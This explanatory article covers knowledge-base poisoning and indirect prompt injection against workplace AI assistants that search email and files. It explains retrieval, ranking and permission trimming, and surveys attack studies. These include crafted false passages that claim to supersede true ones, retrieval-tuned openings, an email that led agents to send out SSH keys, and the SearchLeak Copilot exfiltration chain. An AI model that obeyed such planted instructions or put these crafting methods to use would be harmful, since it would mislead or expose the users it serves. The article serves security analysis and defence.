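# Knowledge-base poisoning of workplace AI assistants that read email, files and shared documents

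## How a workplace assistant answers from email and files

A workplace AI assistant answers an employee's questions using the organisation's own email, files, chats and shared drives. Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google's Gemini Enterprise, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the search function in Slack, an office chat service, all work this way. Each relies on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. This training covers general knowledge, but not a particular firm's travel rules or a customer's latest email. The assistant therefore searches the organisation's content for relevant passages and passes them to the model with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

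The assistant's knowledge base is everything it can search. Staff add to it through their ordinary work, and outsiders add to it by sending email. Poisoning the knowledge base means placing or altering an item there to change what the assistant tells someone else or does for them. Whether the item has any effect depends on the steps between question and answer, which are the same for good and bad content.

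Suppose an employee planning a trip asks how much they may spend on a hotel in Berlin. The knowledge base holds a memo from the finance department with the correct limit, 180 euros a night. It also holds a note about office parking and an old, unapproved draft memo that wrongly gives the limit as 400 euros.

### Building the index

Many assistants look up answers in an index, a searchable copy of the content built in advance, because reading millions of original files for every question would take far too long. Microsoft builds Copilot's index at two levels. One covers text files across the whole organisation in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared files. The other covers a single user's mailbox and the documents that user works with. Administrators can exclude a SharePoint site from the index, but they cannot switch indexing off.

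*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a security study of Copilot, describes how these assistants usually prepare documents for search. The system cuts each document into passages, and a separate model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents its meaning. The model is trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings.

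Searching by meaning can find an email or file that shares no words with the query. In an example from Microsoft, someone wants to find an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the search also covers related words such as "elated" and "amazed". Keyword matching remains better for a surname or an invoice number, so Copilot's index combines the two. In SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft supports searching by meaning for only six file types, including Word documents and PDFs, and supports only keyword matching for the rest.

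### Ranking the passages

When the question arrives, the system turns it into an embedding as well and compares it with the embeddings in the index. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers when one draws them as arrows:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d the embedding of a passage. The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds the results. Dividing by their lengths, with each embedding treated as an arrow, means that only the arrows' directions affect the score. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

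This example uses embeddings of two numbers so that the sum fits on one line. The question's embedding is (1, 0). All the arrows below have length 1, apart from rounding, so dividing by their lengths doesn't change the result.

| Passage | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memo | (0.9, 0.436) | 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.436 | 0.90 |
| True memo | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 | 0.80 |
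| Parking note | (0.1, 0.995) | 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.995 | 0.10 |

The assistant passes only the k highest-ranked passages, called the top-k, to the model. With k = 2, the model receives both memos but not the parking note. With k = 1, it would receive only the false memo.

The false memo ranks first because its text is closer to the question. Perhaps it mentions hotels in Berlin, while the finance department wrote about accommodation in Germany. Cosine similarity measures how close two texts are in subject and wording, and the score does not depend on whether a passage is true, who wrote it or when.

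Microsoft lets developers query the index behind Copilot directly, so they can inspect a commercial version of this step. The service rewrites the query to improve the match, returns at most 25 results, and scores passages by cosine similarity, rescaled from 0 to 1. Microsoft's *Retrieve grounding data* gives a sample response to a question about setting up a company's remote-access network. The best-matching document supplies two passages, with scores of 0.84 and 0.75, and the result also includes the document's title, author and sensitivity label. Microsoft advises developers to send every returned passage to the model.

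Products seldom rank documents by similarity alone. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* lists freshness and the user's context alongside the match with the query, and Copilot's search also uses signals about the people a user works with. Anthropic's *Enterprise Search* mentions confidence scores that reflect how fresh and authoritative a source is. These signals could well rank the finance department's memo above an old draft. But they are only indirect signs of accuracy, since a recent document from a close colleague can be wrong.

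### Permission trimming

A good match may be a document that the employee has no right to open, such as a colleague's salary review. Permission trimming deals with this by retrieving only items that the person asking is allowed to read. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the rule as a condition on each document d in the collection D:

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

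The assistant should retrieve a document only if its relevance to the question q exceeds some threshold θ and the access policy P permits the user u to read it. The permission check is necessary because a search engine that ranks only by relevance will return whatever matches best, including documents the user is not allowed to read. When Arceo and Narsing left out this check in a system that several separate groups shared, between 98 and 100 per cent of their test queries returned another group's data.

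The timing of the permission check affects which passages the model receives. Suppose the employee may not open the false memo, and k is still 2. If the system checks permissions during the search, it retrieves the two best permitted passages, the true memo and the parking note. If it checks after the search, it retrieves both memos, removes the false one, and gives the model only the true memo. Both methods keep the forbidden text from the model, but if the system checks after searching a large shared collection, forbidden items can fill most of the top-k and crowd out useful ones. Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend databases that can filter during the search.

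The vendors of all the large products promise some form of this. Microsoft says that its retrieval service trims results by permission at query time. Gemini Enterprise, according to Google Cloud's *Configure identity provider*, identifies the person searching and checks whether they have access to the documents in the results. OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use enterprise search* give the same assurance for ChatGPT and Claude. Permission trimming protects secrets from people who should not read them, but the permission P(u, d) concerns a document's reader and places no condition on who wrote the text.

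### Connectors and index delay

Few organisations keep all their data with one supplier, so assistants search other services, such as a ticket system, a wiki or another supplier's file store, through links called connectors. There are two ways to build a connector, and this choice is now the biggest difference between products.

Microsoft has more than 100 ready-made connectors to outside content. The synced ones copy each item into the assistant's own index, along with its metadata (such as title and web address) and a list of who may read it, then check the source for changes from time to time. Federated connectors query the outside service when the employee asks a question, without copying its content into the index, and the service returns what that employee may see. Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview* describes such live links to Notion, HubSpot and several other services, so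 one Copilot user may be searching a prebuilt index and live sources at the same time.

Google also supports both copying and live search. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores*, copying takes storage and time but can improve the search, while live search needs no storage and may give poorer results. Gemini Enterprise searches Google Drive live. It sends the query to Drive and combines the results with those from other sources, as Google Cloud's *Set up a Google Drive data store* explains. Drive therefore does part of the ranking by its own rules.

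OpenAI has moved from copying data towards searching it live. *More ways to work with your team* once advertised that ChatGPT could sync data from SharePoint, Dropbox and other services ahead of time to give faster and more accurate answers. OpenAI's current guidance for administrators, *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, says that administrator-managed sync is no longer available and describes live access instead. Anthropic doesn't keep an index of connected services for Claude's enterprise search either.

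Slack's engineers chose to search outside sources live to avoid stale data. Slack's *How we built enterprise search to be secure and private* argues that a system that stores nothing from the source cannot hold an outdated copy of it. An index can be outdated during the index delay, which is the time between a change to an item and the matching change in the index. The length of this delay depends on the kind of change. According to Microsoft, Copilot's index adds new items in a user's mailbox in near real time, adds new files daily from SharePoint sites that two or more people can open, and reflects edits to already indexed files immediately. An edit to an indexed file can therefore reach the assistant sooner than a new file. Actual times may differ from the documented ones.

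Deletions can take longer to reach the index. When Gemini Enterprise copies content from an outside service, it checks for new and edited items every three hours by default. According to Google Cloud, these updates do not pick up deletions or changes in people's access. Deletions are picked up only in a full sync, which an administrator can schedule at intervals from three hours to seven days. A separate sync picks up changes in user accounts and groups, at intervals from 30 minutes to seven days. If the false hotel memo was in such a service and someone deleted it on Monday, the index could still supply it the following weekend. Permission trimming has the same lag when it relies on copied access records, because those may be out of date.

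### One search or several

In the simplest design, the assistant searches once. According to Microsoft, Copilot receives the user's prompt, consults the index and sends an expanded prompt to the language model. After the model responds, Copilot consults the index again for some final processing and returns the answer to the user.

Newer assistants often search repeatedly. In this kind of software, called an agent, the model outputs a request for a search or some other tool, the system runs it and returns the result, and the model may then output another request. Arceo and Narsing represent this as an alternating series of model steps, tool calls and responses that ends when the model makes no further call. Claude's enterprise search, for instance, splits one question into targeted searches across every connected source. According to OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*,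 ChatGPT can run several searches to resolve conflicting details.

For the hotel question, a second search might find the finance department's full travel policy and show that the draft is wrong. Repeated searches also give the model more passages, because each search returns its own top-k. Text from the first search can also shape the wording of the second.

Finally, the model writes the answer, usually with links to its sources. If it has retrieved both memos, it might answer 180 euros, answer 400 euros, or report that the memos conflict. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* warns that Copilot can give outdated answers when a user points it to an earlier version of a file, and advises users to review the sources before acting on anything important.

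### One stream of words

The prompt that reaches the model contains text from several sources. The assistant's supplier writes standing rules, such as how to search and when to cite, the employee writes the question, and the retrieved passages come from whoever wrote the emails and files. RoyChowdhury and colleagues call the result a "modified prompt" because the system combines the retrieved text with the question before the model receives either.

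In *How Copilot Reads Your Emails and Teams Messages*, published by the security firm Zenity Labs, a researcher got Copilot to print the retrieved material in its own prompt. Each email appeared as snippets of text with the sender's name and address and the time of receipt, separated from the rest by text markers. This evidence is a model's printout of its own input at one moment, so the layout may well be different now. The general design is common to language models, which take in a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and continue it.

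A language model receives instructions and retrieved text through the same channel. A well-written database program, by contrast, sends commands through one channel and customer details through another, so a surname can never run as a command. Labels that tell the model a passage is an email are themselves more words in the same sequence. Developers train models to follow the supplier's rules and the user's request and to treat retrieved text as material to work on, but training makes this behavior more likely without guaranteeing it. OpenAI tells administrators that its testing, monitoring and layered safeguards reduce but do not eliminate the risk of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions from text it was only meant to process.

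### The confused deputy

The lack of a boundary matters because the assistant has authority that many of those authors lack. This has long been known in computer security as the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a trusted program into using its authority for a person who lacks it.

For example, a backup program might have permission to read every file on a company's server because its job is to copy them. An intern who isn't allowed to open the salary file could use the program to copy it into the intern's own folder. The program would check its own permission to read the file, not the intern's, and make the copy without anyone breaking a password or changing a permission.

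RoyChowdhury and colleagues apply the idea to Copilot. Permission trimming prevents the version in the backup example, because the assistant searches with only the rights of the person asking. But the prompt can also contain other people's words. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude's connector to Microsoft 365 uses the signed-in employee's permissions. It can search that employee's email and files and, where the organisation allows it, send messages in the employee's name. Whoever wrote a retrieved document may have none of those rights, yet its text enters the same prompt as the employee's request.

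## What counts as poisoning a knowledge base

Colleagues and customers write most of what an assistant retrieves for ordinary reasons, and some of it is wrong. A definition of poisoning has to separate attacks from this everyday mess. An item in the knowledge base is poison when three conditions hold:

1. Someone places the item there, or alters one that is already there.
2. The assistant retrieves it for another person.
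3. The purpose is to change that person's answer, or what the assistant does for them, in a way they would not accept if they knew.

Suppose an employee writes a false memo giving the Berlin hotel limit as 400 euros and saves it in a shared folder. A colleague who checks expense claims asks the assistant what the limit is, and the assistant retrieves the memo and answers 400 euros. All three conditions then hold. Saving the memo is only an attempt at poisoning until the assistant retrieves it to answer someone's question.

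The last words of the third condition exclude legitimate edits, such as the finance department correcting its own memo. Such a correction also alters content so that other people get a different answer, but nobody would call it an attack.

Poisoning also includes planting text that stops a system from answering. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that make the system refuse legitimate questions. Some attacks in the survey target a single known question, while others target any future question about a chosen company or topic, so the attacker doesn't need to know who will ask or how they will word the question.

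### False content and injected instructions

The 400-euro memo is false content. The model treats the limit as fact and passes it on to a reader who believes it. An indirect prompt injection instead contains instructions addressed to the model, perhaps to recommend a certain supplier or forward some files, and it succeeds if the model follows them as though they came from the user.

A model that never followed instructions in retrieved text would still repeat a memo's false hotel limit, because it is meant to report what the memo contains. An injection can work without any false statements. It might also set off any action the assistant can take, including ones unrelated to the user's question, while a false hotel limit affects only answers and bookings that depend on hotel limits.

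One document can contain both false information and instructions to the model. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. Its entry *Retrieval Content Crafting* covers material written to influence a user through retrieval. According to the entry, an attacker can use such material alone or combine it with a prompt injection. The false memo might give the 400-euro limit and also tell the model to leave other memos out of its answer.

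Some sentences are hard to classify as either false content or instructions. For example, a false memo might state that it replaces all earlier limits, as real memos often do. A model that accepts this claim will disregard the true memo, almost as if it had been ordered to. The claim is still false content because it describes the memo's status and doesn't command the model to do anything, so a filter that looks for commands would probably miss it.

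### Poisoned training data

In its older sense, data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data. An attacker slips documents into the text a model learns from, and training on them changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The change affects every organisation that uses the model. According to *Data poisoning*, by the security company Vectra AI, the usual remedy is expensive retraining on clean data.

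Poisoning a knowledge base does not change the model's parameters. It affects only the answers for which the assistant retrieves the poisoned item, and the effect normally stops once someone deletes the item and the search index updates, unless the assistant has saved something from the item in its own memory. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, published by OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software security risks, recommends keeping user-supplied information in a searchable database so that developers can change it without retraining the model.

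The well-known figure of about 250 poisoned documents applies only to poisoning a model's training data. In 2025, Anthropic and other researchers found that this many documents could implant a backdoor in a language model, meaning a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The number stayed roughly constant for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and did not grow with the amount of training data. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish. Vectra AI repeats the researchers' caveat that such a narrow backdoor is "unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models".

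The figure is not an estimate of how many documents an attacker would need to mislead a workplace assistant. That number depends on how the planted text ranks against other passages on the same subject. In the hotel example, with k = 1, one false memo was enough.

Researchers also use the word "backdoor" for some attacks on knowledge bases, which adds to the confusion. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, describe planted documents that a system retrieves only when a question contains a particular trigger. The system answers other questions normally, and the attacker does not change the model.

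### Direct prompt injection and overshared files

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the assistant. Nothing enters the knowledge base and the attacker is the only one asking, so the first two conditions are not met. If permission trimming works, the attacker can reach only content they could already open.

A leak through oversharing is not poisoning, because it involves no false or hostile text. Suppose the personnel department saves a salary review in a folder the whole company can open, and the assistant quotes it to anyone who asks. The content is accurate and nobody meant to change an answer, so the third condition is not met. MITRE's *RAG Databases* treats pulling data out of the system as a separate technique from poisoning, and OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* lists unauthorised access separately from data poisoning.

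Poisoning can still cause a leak. If a planted document contains instructions to find the salary review and send it to an outsider, and the assistant follows them, the result is exfiltration caused by indirect prompt injection. Restricting access to the salary folder would limit the damage but would not remove the planted document.

### Hard cases

**An outdated policy that nobody deleted** is not poisoning. It meets the first two conditions, because someone placed it in the knowledge base and the assistant retrieves it for other people. It fails the third, because its purpose was to inform staff and it was correct at the time. It would be poisoning if an employee took the expired policy from an archive and put it back in the shared folder to get the old, higher limit quoted again, even though everything in the document was once true.

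**A supplier's flattering brochure.** A supplier emails the purchasing department a brochure that calls its own software the best on the market, and the assistant retrieves it when an employee asks for a comparison. The first two conditions hold again. The third fails because buyers know that a brochure is meant to influence them and can discount it. It would hold if the supplier disguised the brochure as an independent review, worded to match the questions that buyers ask their assistants. A truthful brochure written to rank well in the assistant's search is a borderline case. MITRE would probably include it, since its entry covers any content designed to be retrieved and to influence a user.

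If an employee pastes text from a website into the assistant and asks for a summary, and the text contains hidden instructions, this is an indirect prompt injection outside the knowledge base. It meets the third condition, because the website's author had a hostile purpose, but not the first two, because nobody put the text anywhere the assistant searches and the assistant did not retrieve it.

An email with the same instructions would count as poison even if the assistant retrieved it only once and the recipient then deleted it, because the mailbox is part of the knowledge base. Vectra AI instead describes poisoning as corruption that persists across users and sessions, and says the effect of prompt injection typically ends with the session. The short-lived email would hardly count as poison by that standard. Where the text is stored is a better test than how long it lasts, because it shows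 which controls apply. An organisation can restrict who writes to its mailboxes and folders, but it can't control what a website's author publishes.

**A security report that quotes an attack.** A security team writes a report on a malicious email and includes the instructions it contained. An assistant later retrieves the report to answer a colleague's question. This case doesn't meet the third condition, because the team wanted to warn people. The model may still follow the quoted instructions, because it receives them in the same stream of text as everything else.

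**SearchLeak.** An outsider's text made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a victim's email, which resembles poisoning, but the text arrived in a web link. *SearchLeak*, published in June 2026 by the data security company Varonis, traces the attack to three linked flaws. First, a link to Copilot's search page could carry a search query, which Copilot treated as a prompt to carry out. An attacker could therefore send an employee a genuine microsoft.com link that, after one click, made Copilot search the mailbox and put what it found into the web address of an image. Second, Copilot's page disarmed such images only after the response was complete, by which time the browser had already requested this one. Third, the page accepted images only from approved sites, but these included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose image search then contacted the attacker's server using the address that contained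 the stolen text.

Microsoft has fixed the flaws, which it rated critical. The third condition holds, but the first fails because the malicious prompt travelled in a link and the attacker placed nothing in the knowledge base. The second also fails, because Copilot retrieved the victim's own genuine email. SearchLeak was an unusual prompt injection because the instructions arrived as the user's own prompt, though the user had not written them. Stricter rules about who can add content to the knowledge base would not have stopped it.

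### Whether intent should matter

The third condition is open to challenge, because a stale memo and a planted one can produce the same wrong answer. OWASP states that data poisoning can be intentional or unintentional. Its 2026 text on data and model poisoning, which Vectra AI quotes, also names an adversary "(or unsafe process)" as the cause.

There is a good case for this broader usage, because the employee overspends on the hotel either way, and whoever finds the wrong memo may never learn why it was there. An organisation that cares only about correct answers has reason to remove both kinds.

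*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives two requirements for a successful attack. The planted text must resemble the target question closely enough to be among the top-k passages retrieved, and it must be misleading enough to override the answer the model would otherwise have given. An attacker can revise a text until it meets both requirements, but an outdated memo would meet them only by chance. Success rates from experiments with crafted texts are therefore a poor guide to the harm from ordinary errors.

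Intent also changes what the organisation should do next. A stale memo only needs to be corrected or deleted. If the memo was planted, the organisation also has to find out who wrote it, what else they planted and whether they still have access. These differences justify keeping intent in the definition, though staff can correct the wrong answer before anyone has established the motive.

### How the published categories differ

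The name of the attack varies. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a much-cited attack paper, calls it "knowledge corruption". The main catalogues and surveys also sort attacks by different features, so the same planted document can appear under different headings.

| Scheme | Sorts attacks by | Planted false memo | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Type of weakness | Vector and embedding weaknesses, or data and model poisoning | The same, or prompt injection |
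| MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* | Attacker's technique | RAG poisoning | RAG poisoning |
| Xu and colleagues | Where the attacker first acts | Knowledge poisoning | Knowledge poisoning, or retrieved-context exploitation |
| Tran and colleagues | Attacker's aim, then mechanism | Corpus poisoning | Prompt injection |
| Mu and colleagues | Part of the system under attack | Data poisoning | Indirect attack |

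OWASP's headings overlap the most. Its 2025 entry on vectors and embeddings gives, as an example of data poisoning, a résumé with hidden instructions for a recruitment system to recommend the candidate, which is an indirect prompt injection. OWASP (2026) released a new edition in August. According to the security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the vector entry kept its scope, while the prompt injection entry grew to cover instructions that persist in an assistant's memory.

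Poisoning is hard to count because the categories overlap. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents for the new edition and classified 6,639 of them, but a case in which a planted memo misled someone could fall under poisoning, vector weaknesses or misinformation. Vectra AI checked industry surveys and reports for a figure on how often data poisoning of any kind happens and found none.

MITRE puts false content and injected instructions under one heading but separates attacks by the route the content takes. RAG poisoning means placing content in data that the system indexes, while *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers content placed where an agent's tool will fetch it. If a synced connector copies a false memo from a wiki into the index, the attack is RAG poisoning. If the assistant searches the wiki live, the same memo fits better under tool data poisoning. An employee using the assistant would notice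 no difference. MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* describes a fake document embedded inside a real one, so that the model mistakes part of a single passage for a separate search result. Nobody can delete the fake directly because it has no index entry of its own.

The academic surveys disagree even about how to classify a single paper, RoyChowdhury and colleagues' study of Copilot. Xu and colleagues file it under knowledge poisoning, because the attacker's first step is to add a document. Tran and colleagues file it under attacks on privacy, because one of its experiments exposed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document.

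These choices affect any estimate of how much research exists. Xu and colleagues classify 42 of 64 attack papers as knowledge poisoning and only one as retrieved-context exploitation, their term for instructions that reach the model through retrieved text. The split is lopsided because they count papers on planting instructions in documents as poisoning. Tran and colleagues would classify some of those 42 as prompt injection.

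## How a false document is retrieved and believed

Mu and colleagues give two requirements for a successful attack, which for a planted memo mean that the assistant must retrieve it and believe it. Published success rates range from almost zero to nearly 100 per cent, largely because these requirements are much easier to meet in some experiments than in others.

The chance of success is the product of two probabilities:

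P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(believed | retrieved)

P(retrieved) is the share of questions for which the false passage reaches the model. P(believed | retrieved) is the share of those questions that the model answers with the passage's claim. Suppose employees ask about Berlin hotels in many different ways. If the search returns the false memo for half of these questions, and the model repeats the 400-euro limit in half of those cases, a quarter of the answers are wrong. A memo does no harm if the search never finds it, however persuasive it is, or if the model always rejects it. The formula also works for planted instructions, with "obeyed" in place of "believed".

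### Reaching the top-k

Many early tests of planted instructions skipped the search step. In some, the user asked about their latest email, which was the hostile text. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search for an ordinary question would return such text. They used 11 public search collections on subjects such as finance, medicine and fact checking, each with 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, they planted one text, a command to answer "Yes" whatever the question was. None of these texts reached the top five search results.

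They then added a short opening to the command to bring the whole text's embedding closer to the question's. This works because a single list of numbers represents the entire passage, so a few words can shift it substantially even when the rest is about something else. The attacker needs only embeddings from the model that the search uses, to measure how close a draft comes to the expected question, and doesn't need to see the company's documents. Some suppliers sell these embeddings as a service. In one test, an opening raised the cosine similarity between a question and unrelated commands from about −0.1 to as much as 0.76.

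The command reached the top five results almost every time in seven of the collections with an opening of five to ten tokens. It typically needed about 15 tokens to get there more than 80 per cent of the time in the two harder collections, MS MARCO, which consists of web search questions, and ArguAna, whose queries are whole arguments averaging 193 words. Preparing an opening cost $0.21 per target question with OpenAI's embedding model and no more than $0.76 with any model tested.

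The attack's success depended on how well the genuine documents already matched the question, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. Chang and colleagues measured the match by the score of the fifth-best genuine passage, which a planted text has to beat to enter the top five. In a medical collection this score averaged about 0.64 and the attack never failed. In MS MARCO it averaged 0.75 for the questions on which the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those on which it failed. By this measure, a firm with dozens of closely matching documents about hotel limits is harder to attack than a firm with one.

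The attacker also has to know or guess the embedding model. Openings built with one small open model reached the top five results only 10 per cent of the time when the search used OpenAI's model. Openings built with OpenAI's model reached the top five an average of 74 per cent of the time across the eight models tested.

These experiments cover only search by embeddings, whereas Copilot's index also matches keywords. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested the effect of combining the two on 67,941 posts from a question-and-answer site about computer security. Each attack planted two documents, and both had to reach the top five search results. This happened in 19 of 50 attacks with embeddings alone and in none when keyword matching was added.

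That result holds only against an attacker who ignores the keywords. When Thornton tuned the documents for both kinds of search, both documents reached the top five in all 25 trials, although this test used a smaller sample of 2,000 posts. The paper gives a lower success rate for these attacks, 20 to 44 per cent, because it counts an attack as a failure if the documents also turn up for too many harmless questions. An attacker who wants the assistant to quote a false hotel limit may not care whether the memo also appears when a colleague asks about train tickets.

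### One hostile email in a mailbox

Chang and colleagues also tested a complete attack on email. They took one employee's mailbox from the public archive of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and generated ten questions that this person might ask an assistant. One was a request for a summary of how the firm checked deals and confirmed them with brokers, which many genuine emails in the mailbox already discussed. For each question, they added one hostile email with instructions to run a program that would send out the user's SSH keys, which are files that let a person log in to other computers.

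In a workflow that divided the task among several agents, the most effective version of the email stole the keys in 80 per cent of trials ("over 80%" in the paper's abstract). All the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the figure may not hold for current assistants.

The search returned the email in the top five results every time, even though the agents often reworded the user's question before searching. Success therefore depended on what the agents did after retrieving it. When a single GPT-4o agent handled the whole task, it ran the program in only 2 to 4 per cent of trials. Chang and colleagues suggest that in the larger workflow, the agent that runs programs receives the code from another agent and never sees the email behind it. An email meant only to dictate the answer also reached the top five every time, but GPT-4o gave that answer in at most 16 per cent of trials.

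### Why a false memo needs less help

A passage that only states something false is retrieved much more easily than one that contains a command. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) planted passages that stated a wrong answer in an encyclopedic style, without tuning them for the search. In three of the four systems tested, about 61.5 per cent of these passages ranked in the top ten among 2.68 million Wikipedia passages.

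This result differs from the finding that unoptimised text never reached the top five, even though one of the 11 collections in that study was the same Wikipedia collection. The main reason is the subject of the planted text. A false passage on who starred in a film names the film and the role, so its embedding is close to that of a question about them, whereas a command to answer "Yes" shares no subject with the question. Korn also counted the top ten instead of the top five and used a different embedding model, which may explain some of the difference.

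A false memo about hotel limits in Berlin already matches the subject of a question about those limits, and it probably shares keywords with the question. An attacker can make the memo more likely to be retrieved by repeating the expected question in its text. Korn's second set of planted passages did this, and the search returned nearly all of them.

### From five planted passages to one

PoisonedRAG, the attack by Zou and colleagues, planted five passages for each target question in a system that gave the model five passages. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on several models and question sets. Korn objects that planted text can then fill all five places, leaving the model no genuine passage to compare it with. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) limited PoisonedRAG to one planted passage and reported lower success rates, ranging from 25 to 73 per cent across eight models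 and three question sets.

CorruptRAG, published in 2025 by Baolei Zhang and colleagues, was designed to work with a single planted passage. The passage states the false answer and claims that the correct one is outdated, which undermines the genuine passages before the model compares them. A false memo does the same when it states that it replaces all earlier hotel limits. Two versions of the attack succeeded 95 and 97 per cent of the time on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia.

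Both attack papers tested only plain RAG, with one search followed by one answer. Korn compared it with three other designs, using GPT-5-mini as the model throughout. The test covered 921 questions from Natural Questions for which the search could find a correct passage, with one planted passage for each. The designs worked as follows:

- **Plain RAG** searches once and gives the model ten passages.
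- **A searching agent** decides when to search, can reword the query and search again, and can open single documents.
- **Multi-agent debate** gives each of the ten passages to a separate agent. The agents argue for several rounds, after which another call to the model writes the answer.
- **The recursive design** collects every passage from the relevant Wikipedia articles, typically about 2,600 of them. The model writes small programs to search and compare parts of this material.

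Each design was tested on the plain false passages and on a set worded adversarially using CorruptRAG's method. An attack counted as successful only if the system gave the false answer and not the correct one. The success rates below cover the questions that each design answered correctly when no false passages were planted.

| Design | Correct answers with no poison | Success of adversarial wording | Success of a plain false passage, once retrieved |
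|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 92.0% | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| Multi-agent debate | 56.6% | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| Searching agent | 92.4% | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| Recursive design | 91.5% | 24.4% | 16.1% |

The searching agent did well against plain false passages, probably because its further searches found other passages that gave the same correct answer. Adversarial wording nearly tripled the attack's success against the agent. Of the agent's wrong answers under the adversarial attack, 63 per cent repeated the planted passage's language about outdated sources or the latest data, compared with 34 per cent for plain RAG. ChatGPT and Claude also run several searches, so they resemble the searching agent more than plain RAG, although they use other models and have safeguards that this experiment left out.

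The recursive design was the most resistant. This may be because the planted passage was one among thousands instead of one among ten, or because the model could compare sources systematically, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. The number of passages is probably not the whole explanation, because this design picked up 94.5 per cent of the plain false passages and still rejected most of them. It was also slow, with a typical answer taking 79.5 seconds, compared with 11.0 for the searching agent and 6.4 for plain RAG.

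The debate results are hard to interpret because Korn's version, rebuilt from published code, gave no definite answer to 41.4 per cent of questions even when nothing was planted. This reduced the number of confident wrong answers, but also the number of useful ones.

Users would seldom have known that anything was wrong. Under the adversarial attack, plain RAG gave the correct answer and pointed out the suspicious source in 7.5 per cent of cases, and the searching agent did so in 14.9 per cent. These figures are too high, because a language model classified the responses, and a check against human labels showed that only about half of those it put in this category belonged there.

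### Multiplying the two hurdles

The plain false passages allow a check on the formula. For plain RAG, the search returned about 61.5 per cent of them, and the model accepted 49.3 per cent of those it received:

0.615 × 0.493 ≈ 0.303

The estimate is 30.3 per cent, and Korn measured 30.7 per cent. The two needn't match exactly, because the retrieval figure covers all 921 questions, while the 49.3 per cent covers only those that plain RAG answered correctly without poison. The same calculation gives 9.2 per cent for the searching agent, against a measured 9.4 per cent, and 27.5 per cent for the debate, against a measured 28.0 per cent.

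Adversarial wording raised both probabilities, so Korn calculated how much each increase contributed to the higher success rate. On questions where both the plain and the adversarial passage reached the model, any difference in success had to come from the text itself. Over all 921 questions, the adversarial attack on plain RAG succeeded 50.2 percentage points more often than the plain attack, with 32.2 points due to better persuasion and 18.0 to better retrieval.

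Persuasion mattered even more for the searching agent, where it accounted for 30.2 of the 34.5 points, and it explained almost all of the 8.4-point gap for the recursive design. But the debating agents accepted adversarial passages no more often than plain ones, perhaps because the persuasive phrasing got lost in the discussion.

The attack tended to succeed in every design when the question had a short factual answer, such as a hotel limit. It failed more often when the answer was longer and had several parts.

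### Newer models and stricter scoring

Korn's results come from one fairly small model. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested single-passage attacks on eight models, including GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in any of these studies. OpenAI has since released a newer one. CorruptRAG's wording succeeded on 69 to 91 per cent of questions with GPT-5.5, depending on the question set, but on only 36 to 57 per cent with the older GPT-4o.

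Their own attack names the correct answer, denies it, and offers a reason why earlier sources got it wrong. It succeeded 41 to 61 per cent of the time on GPT-4o and 31 to 44 per cent on GPT-5.5. No wording worked best on every model, so a test with one attack can make a model look much safer or weaker than it is. In a test on four of the models, removing the denial lowered the attack's average success rate by 17.1 percentage points, which suggests that a false passage works better when it accounts for the evidence against it.

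These percentages overstate how often the models were misled, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted any response that contained the false answer. A response that mentions the 400-euro limit to reject it would count as a success for the attacker. The apparent weakness of GPT-5.5 might partly reflect a tendency to discuss both answers, though the paper doesn't test this.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured how much the scoring method affects the attack's success rate. They planted one passage for each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set in which most answers require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. The false answer appeared in 60 of Llama 3 8B's responses. A second model, used to check whether each response endorsed the false answer, classified 35 as endorsing it and another nine as uncertain. Korn's stricter rule had a smaller effect. The false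 answer appeared in about 92 per cent of plain RAG's responses to the adversarial attack, and 83.0 per cent counted as successes under the stricter rule when all 921 questions were included.

### The latest single-passage results

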